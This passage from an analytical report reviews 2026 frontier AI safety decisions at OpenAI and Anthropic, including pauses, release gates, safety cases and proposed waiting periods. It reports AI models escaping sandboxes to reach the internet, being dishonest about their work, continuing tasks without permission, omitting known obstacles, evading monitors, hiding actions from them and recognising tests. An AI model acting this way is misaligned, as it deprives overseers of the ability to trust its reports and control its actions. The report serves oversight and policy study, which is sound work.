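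OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors, although this varies a lot between tasks. Over a year, that equals about ten weeks of those models' computing, so monitoring may well cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause did.

### What OpenAI learned about Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

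Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI gathered stronger evidence that Astra could do this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

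Experts then examined how Astra performed against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that, when the browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an account with no special privileges full control.

These results closely resemble the first condition for Critical, but the published examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the condition refers to many critical systems. Either OpenAI had further results or it chose to be cautious.

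OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a finding. It did not need a slow uplift trial, because the question was what Astra could do without human guidance.

### Why a finding of greater danger led to a release

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. Astra's safeguards were unfinished on 7 August. By 1 September, OpenAI was more confident that Astra was dangerous, but believed it could contain the danger. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and began releasing Astra that day.

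One danger was that criminals would use Astra. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, a large improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI therefore supplemented Astra's refusals with separate classifiers that check for misuse, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version released to the public in September was therefore less capable in cybersecurity than the model OpenAI had rated Critical.

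The other danger was that Astra would cause harm without anyone asking it to. OpenAI gave the model very hard security tasks and added "honeypots", tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took these opportunities in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and the model never tried to get round the decision. OpenAI also monitors the released model and can stop a task if it detects unauthorised behaviour. It warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

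According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The attacks were simulated and did not affect real systems.

Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI mainly tested whether Astra respected explicit restrictions, and a model can respect those and still behave badly in situations they don't cover. OpenAI's monitors might also stop such an attack in real use. But OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" needs qualifying, because its accuracy depends heavily on which behaviour people test.

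### The eleven-day pause in September

On 20 September a research model that was supposed to train offline found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, adds that the incident leaked users' images. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

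The alert came quickly, but staff seem to have responded slowly. OpenAI's August rule gave them 30 minutes after a highest-priority alert to either show that it was a false alarm or pause the run. If the monitors gave this alert that priority, staff would have missed the limit by about two hours.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had taken further precautions. The pause seems not to have affected customers, since the activities OpenAI later resumed were training and internal use. During the pause, OpenAI still used teams of AI agents to test whether they could break out of its research environments.

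In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said its agents had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They exploited unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a difficult route existed.

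One of the flaws, in the widely used data-compression tool Brotli, could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that programmers had corrected the fault in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the danger, so the tests also made software outside OpenAI safer.

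OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish article about an essay that OpenAI published on 30 November, still called it unclear whether the pause was in force. The essay, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is consistent with the October date. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they described the pause as something OpenAI had done in September "at a real competitive cost".

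Outsiders did not confirm that it was safe to restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

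There is good reason to want such a check. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August because it believed its new security requirements were adequate, and 23 days later a model in training got onto the internet. The expanded monitoring caught the model quickly, so the August work was useful. But OpenAI had overestimated how well its environments would contain a model, and it made the October decision on its own, as it had the August one.

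### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the models in the September pause. OpenAI designed it to handle more complex tasks with less human help, and planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not go ahead with that release, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

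The model fell short of OpenAI's alignment standard in two ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, because it was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when using them might be unsafe.

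Jain also described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence is useful when the obstacle is a hard calculation, but not when it is a missing permission, which the model may try to get around. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI holds models to a particularly high bar when it releases them to users. She did not publicly give a pass mark.

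The decision shows how alignment tests differ from capability thresholds. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, although the model was Critical in cybersecurity, because it trusted the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model behaved, and did not announce that the model had crossed any new threshold.

According to the Journal's report, quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to put GPT-6.1 Astra's base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training, so OpenAI could keep the results of the earlier stages, which are usually very expensive. It also still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

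OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an upgrade. That is a modest delay to avoid a model that misreports its work, though the timing was awkward because Anthropic had a strong new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi thought Anthropic now had a clear lead at the high end, and suggested that it hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up.

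GPT-6.2 did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

That is close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may well have had it to a much smaller degree, and failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than falsely claiming to have finished a task. But without a published pass mark or a direct comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 had improved enough or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

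GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will score too well, so Zvi argues that similar scores on the same tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be too pessimistic, since a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. Still, a developer that bases a release on alignment tests needs to know whether the model acts the same way outside them.

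### A safety case before training

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed a new requirement that would apply during training, before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

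Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's proposal would apply safety cases to training, during which its model had reached the internet eight days earlier.

A safety case begins with a main claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the test environment". The developer divides it into smaller claims, for example that the model is unlikely to try to escape, that the sandbox will hold if it tries, and that monitors and staff will stop it if the sandbox fails. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer can then reject a specific step, which is much harder when a company only lists its precautions.

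It also matters whether the steps are independent. Suppose a model tries to escape in one run out of 100, the sandbox fails in one attempt out of 20, and the monitors miss one escape out of ten. If these failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens once in 20,000 runs. But a model skilled enough to get through the sandbox may also be better at evading the monitors. If the monitors miss half of these escapes, the figure is one in 4,000, five times as high. A good safety case would have to justify the assumption of independence, and the vulnerability that METR and Redwood found is a reason to doubt it.

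The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI guidelines that recommend removing training tasks that reward cheating, attacking sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and pausing a run automatically when monitors raise a serious alarm. They also recommend storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover a model's use by staff or its release.

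OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new and complex behaviour. Aircraft engineers usually know how a part can fail, but nobody knows before a training run exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so some of the evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models. OpenAI could reduce this problem by renewing the safety case at fixed points during the run.

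By 18 November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether each stage's protections are sufficient, and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee those decisions. Zvi did not know whether the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. Much of its value would depend on whether the people who review a safety case can stop the run, and whether any of them are independent of the team that wants to start it.

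### Whether the gates worked

OpenAI presents the pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it slows down when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is most convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, because staff found a fault in tests before the release, compared the model with its predecessor and cancelled a launch that was weeks away. Zvi praised OpenAI for cancelling the launch and for being open about it, and considered it good news on balance. GPT-6 Astra's delay in August also began with a test result, which OpenAI acted on before it was certain.

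Even the GPT-6.1 decision is limited evidence. Altman told CNBC that it was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, because few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. But this means OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety standard favoured the same decision. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that is dangerous mainly to other people.

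The two training pauses look less like gates, which are supposed to prevent incidents, and more like emergency brakes. TechCrunch, as summarised by 凤凰网, emphasises that OpenAI stopped training in September only after a series of security incidents, including unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses were valuable, but they do not show that the earlier checks were adequate. In both cases OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself when it had met them.

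Altman and Brockman's essay addresses part of this problem by proposing that all frontier developers be required to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Shared rules would also ease the competitive pressure on careful companies. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

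OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model has a lower score.

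Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and a developer can track it during training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity would have been little help with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model can predict text very well and still be dishonest about its work.

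OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, since both of its restarts relied on monitoring. It is also a demanding threshold for OpenAI, which had released GPT-6.2 Astra thirteen days before the essay appeared. OpenAI's system card describes that model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests.

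## Anthropic's waiting period and training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the day OpenAI called for shared limits on frontier AI, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The paper proposed a law to slow the most advanced AI development and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. One step was a new kind of delay, in which Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

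### Four measures that press reports ran together

Anthropic had delayed four things that were easy to confuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) begins with a paused release and then describes six more weeks for researchers to develop protections. But the six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic had not started to train, while the paused releases concern other models.

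| Measure | Anthropic's reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | In January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| General release of some new frontier models is on hold | Its misuse classifiers are not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers have improved |
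| One frontier model does not go into full internal deployment as planned | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No published test |
| A new frontier model may not help improve later ones for 14 days | To stop AI-driven research from accelerating out of control | After 14 days, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait in future |

Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. OpenAI's pauses had interrupted reinforcement learning, a later stage. Waiting before pretraining is safer in one respect, because a model that doesn't exist cannot escape or be stolen. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it is hard to judge that number without knowing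 how serious the issues were. According to Scripps News, Anthropic is also setting up computing systems designed to better protect model weights from theft.

The hold on general release did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model. It had taken the same precaution with Mythos Preview in February, but for only 24 hours.

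The 14-day wait applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier. Researchers may still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work, which lets them study it and gives safety research the best available tool. The wait has a fixed length, while the other three delays depend, at least loosely, on Anthropic improving something. Anthropic could choose to wait longer after a bad test result, but the rule doesn't specify a result that would require it to.

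### Why delaying public release is not enough

A delay before public release protects people from what customers might do with a model, but it doesn't limit the developer, which may be using the model to build the next one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

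Those estimates came from informal polls, and a programmer who finishes a task twelve times faster may still have to wait days for an experiment to run. But even a much smaller effect would matter, because a model with a fault its developer has not noticed, such as a tendency to hide its mistakes, could influence the design or testing of its successor before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

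Delaying releases can also widen the gap between insiders and the public. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and releases each one four months later. The public is then one generation behind the company's staff. If AI speeds up the research and a new model arrives every two months, the same four-month delay leaves the public two generations behind. Outside researchers who can study only released models would be testing for problems the company encountered two models ago. The delay might also help the company's research a little, because computers that aren't serving customers can run experiments.

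Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, argues that oversight happens between an internal advance and its disclosure, if it happens at all. This is a good reason to put a gate before internal research use. A gate before public release is still necessary, because Anthropic's 14-day wait would not fix a weak misuse classifier.

### METR's evidence of faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main outside evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews. Its staff studied internal data but did not try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and that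 METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate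 was 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep.

The published benchmark results therefore suggest that some acceleration is likely but do not establish a doubling. METR's central estimate is also based on interviews and on internal evidence that readers cannot see.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and that guess is right, its pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

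METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and was not confident. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, less than a year away. He may be right, but most of the speed-up METR found came from AI assisting human researchers, and doubling their pace doesn't prove that AI can soon replace them.

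Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up their work, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a fair reason to hide a training method, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

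METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

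Whether AI has slightly less or slightly more than doubled the pace matters because an AI-driven doubling is one way to reach the threshold at which Anthropic's policy can require a delay, depending on what competitors do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration by the time of the November report. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

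### The proposed legal wait

Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary. The proposal also includes risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside each company.

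The power to extend the wait may matter more than its basic length. A developer has little reason to look hard for problems if it can start using the model on day 61 whatever it finds. If an agency can extend the wait, the developer has to satisfy someone who doesn't profit from the research. But the law would need to specify what the agency must find before extending a wait and how long the extension could last. Otherwise a company could face the same uncertainty Anthropic faced over Fable 5 in June.

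A wait of 60 to 90 days would also affect research much more than Anthropic's 14-day wait. The company finished three internal models between July and October. Researchers could usually use each model before the next was ready if they waited 14 days, but a 90-day wait might leave them working with a model two or three generations old.

Amodei also proposed a stronger measure. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his call to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He was also open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he preferred thresholds because they give companies an incentive to build safer technology. Improving its safeguards would let a company move past a threshold but would not let it go faster under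 a computing limit.

### How much time a wait would buy

Two days after the essay appeared, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated how much the wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Gould and Bostock added the wait to the latest model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

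In the forecasting model, AI speeds up AI research, so each new system helps researchers reach the next one sooner. Gould and Bostock assume that researchers keep working during the wait with the best system already in use. Because that system is only slightly worse than the new one, they lose much less than 60 days of progress each time. These losses add up over successive generations, so the total delay is longer than a single wait.

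A simplified version of the calculation makes this easier to see. If each wait ends before the next model is finished, the extra time for one generation is

extra days = w × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

where w is the length of the wait and the speeds are those of research with the old and new models. Suppose each model makes research 50% faster than its predecessor did. In a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model achieve what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. The next model arrives 20 days late, and the wait after it costs another 20. After six generations the company is 120 days behind. These numbers are invented and the forecasting model is more complicated, but delays accumulate in the same way.

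The time lost depends heavily on how much better each new model is. If each one tripled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay research by 40 days per generation. If the law stopped all research on capabilities during the wait, including work with older models, the delay would be the full 60 days, or almost a year over six generations. If each new model arrives before the previous wait ends, researchers fall further behind and lose more time.

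Companies would also adapt in ways that would make the real delay shorter than the calculated one. In the invented example, combining the six improvements into three larger ones would reduce the delay from 120 days to 100. This would be bad for safety, because one large jump in ability is harder to prepare for than two small ones. A company could also claim that a new model did not advance the frontier, or that a project was safety work.

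Gould and Bostock's estimate is a strong objection to relying on the wait alone. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and four months is much less than that. But their figures don't include his proposal to block models at capability thresholds, which could cause a much longer delay if safeguards were not ready.

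The wait is also meant to let people study a new model before it helps build another. In the invented example, staff would get 60 days with each of six models, or 360 days of study, while the wait would delay superintelligence by only 120 days. The usefulness of those days depends on what staff do with them. Anthropic's worst incidents with Mythos Preview came to light over weeks of ordinary work, so 60 days of heavy testing would probably reveal much more than 14 days would.

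### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei considers a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits in medicine and science, and he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe they could not, he writes, it would stop. He wants Anthropic to lead by example, so that other companies copy its precautions to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that leading also accelerates the whole field.

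People who want a full pause think this accepts far too much risk. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the danger more than companies' own policies could, though he expected it to be politically difficult and costly. METR's findings make this argument more urgent. A waiting period slows the cycle in which AI improves AI, but lets it continue. If nobody yet knows how to control the systems at the end of that cycle, reaching them four months later may not help much.

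In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build advanced AI safely, or why the company would recognise in time that it could not. Zvi considers the American lead over China large enough that competition is a weaker objection than Amodei suggests. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would help distinguish the fear of falling behind from the belief that development should continue anyway.

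A full pause would require an agreement that is hard to reach and enforce. It would also need a condition for ending, which is hard to write when researchers disagree about what would count as proof of safety. Amodei's promise to stop has the same weakness, since he has not specified the evidence that would change his mind. The disagreement is mainly about whether safety research can keep up with slower AI progress, and neither side has shown whether it can.

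### Regulatory capture and rivals who keep going

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that rules for frontier companies favour those that can afford large legal teams and let them shut out new competitors. This is a common concern about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules in their own favour. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion in its stock market listing, could easily bear costs that would burden a smaller company trying to catch up.

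The criticism is stronger for audits and embedded evaluators, which cost money and so burden a small company more, than for a waiting period. A waiting period mainly delays release, and the leading company probably loses most from that because it has the best model to leave unused. The draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in private gives critics better grounds for suspicion. In October, journalists obtained a version under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of deaths and injuries or damage above a set level. That version is much weaker than what Amodei proposed in public six weeks later.

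Another objection is that rivals may not wait. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. In September, one of its staff had described seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind had supported the call for a slowdown, but it is much easier to support a general slowdown than to delay a particular model. A developer that waits alone therefore faces the problem that led Anthropic to drop its unconditional pledge to pause.

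A law would solve this problem among American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart, but it would not bind developers in China. He says the American lead over them is rarely more than six to 12 months, so a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of a lead of that size if Chinese developers did not slow down too. He proposes to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, but the calculation shows why he would accept a wait of a few months and still oppose an indefinite pause by one country.

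### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches' most practical criticism is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. The company chose the original November date, will decide when its security and alignment are good enough, and controls the records of when pretraining starts. It also decides which projects count as safety work during the 14 days. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

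The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October is some evidence that the training delay is real. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights better. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But the prospectus doesn't show how ready the company was to start in November. If it would have needed most of the six weeks to prepare anyway, the delay held it back much less than Amodei suggests.

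Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee, could answer part of this criticism. Johnson names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among the evaluators at Anthropic. With access to computing records, they could check when pretraining starts and which projects use a new model during its first 14 days. They could also examine projects that Anthropic has labelled as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, might make it both safer and more capable.

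The arrangement does not yet provide that assurance. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches points out that he assigned no one to check the 14 days or publish a record of them. Zvi doubts that evaluators have the same access as employees, because companies also want to protect their intellectual property. METR's study of research speed was separate from the embedded programme, but it suggests that the public may not see all of the evidence.

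Whether Anthropic complied with the wait should be easier to report than what caused faster research. An evaluator could state that Anthropic had not used the new model for work on future models' capabilities for 14 days, or describe any exceptions in general terms, without revealing how the company trains its models. Confirming the original November date would be harder because the evaluator would have to rely on the company's planning documents and staff's memories.

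## Calculating whether to wait

Most of the delays described so far meant losing some months of benefit for a better chance of avoiding harm. Simple arithmetic can show when that trade is worthwhile and which facts the answer depends on.

### An invented example

Suppose a new model would yield 1 unit of benefit a month for 12 months, until a better model replaces it. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a loss of 100. These numbers are invented. On average, releasing the model now is worth

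12 − 0.10 × 100 = 2

which is slightly better than never releasing it.

Now suppose the developer can run a three-month trial that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. The model has an 81% chance of being safe and cleared (0.9 × 0.9) and a 2% chance of being dangerous and cleared (0.1 × 0.2). If the developer releases it only when the trial clears it, there is an 83% chance of release, with nine months of benefit left. Waiting is worth

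0.83 × 9 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.47

or 3.47 more than releasing now. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to be if the developer makes it after a test instead of before. If this trial gave an instant result, its information would be worth 5.96. The three-month delay uses up 2.49 of that.

The trial is valuable only because the developer would act on the result. A cleared model has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, while a flagged one has a 47% chance. A developer that would release the model either way should skip the trial, because waiting for the result would lose three months of benefit without reducing the danger.

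Each month of waiting reduces its value by 0.83, so waiting is no longer worthwhile if the trial takes more than about 7.2 months. The largest laboratory trial of biological risk required eight weeks of bench work, plus time for recruitment, preparation and analysis.

The developer could also release the model now under safeguards that reduce the benefit by 20%, to 9.6. This choice is worth 8.6 if the safeguards remove 90% of the expected loss, but only 4.6 if they remove half.

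| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release now without safeguards | 2 |
| Release now, with safeguards that remove half of the loss | 4.6 |
| Wait three months and release only if cleared | 5.47 |
| Release now, with safeguards that remove 90% of the loss | 8.6 |

Safeguards are a better choice than the trial if they remove more than about 59% of the expected loss. The case for releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections therefore depended heavily on how well those protections worked.

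### How much evidence should trigger a pause

The same calculation works with any numbers. Let

- b be the benefit per month, and T the months before a better model replaces this one
- p be the probability that the model is dangerous, and L the loss if it is
- d be the length of the trial in months
- s be the share of dangerous models the trial catches, and c the share of safe models it clears

The probability that the trial clears the model is Q = (1 − p)c + p(1 − s). Waiting is better than releasing now if

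p × s × L > b × [T − Q(T − d)]

The left side is the loss that the trial prevents (8 in the example), and the right side is the benefit lost by waiting (4.53).

Solving for p gives the probability of danger at which a developer should pause for the trial:

p = b[T − c(T − d)] ÷ [sL − b(T − d)(s + c − 1)]

In the example this is 3.9 ÷ 73.7, or about 5.3%. Above about 31%, even a model that passed the trial would be too dangerous to release, so the developer should hold the model back until it has a better test or a safer model.

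Safeguards change these limits. With the weaker safeguards, which remove half of the loss, the developer should release normally if the probability of danger is below 4.8%, use the safeguards if it is between 4.8% and 6.3%, and wait for the trial if it is between 6.3% and 31%. With the stronger safeguards, waiting for this trial is never the best of these choices, and the developer should use the safeguards whenever the probability is above 2.7%.

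The probability of danger after a warning sign, such as a surprisingly high score on a virology test, depends on the developer's starting estimate and on how much more often dangerous models show the sign than safe ones do. If the developer starts at 1%, a sign that is 5.5 times as common among dangerous models raises the probability to 5.3%, enough to justify the pause. If the developer starts at 3%, a sign that is only 1.8 times as common is enough.

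A developer needs much weaker evidence to justify a pause as the possible loss grows. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the developer should pause when the probability of danger reaches about 0.5%. If it already put that probability at 1%, it should pause without any new warning. This is a good argument for acting when a developer merely cannot rule out a severe danger, as OpenAI did with Astra. A slower trial raises the threshold. If the trial took six months instead of three, the threshold in the original example would rise from 5.3% to 8.7%.

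### Harm that cannot be undone

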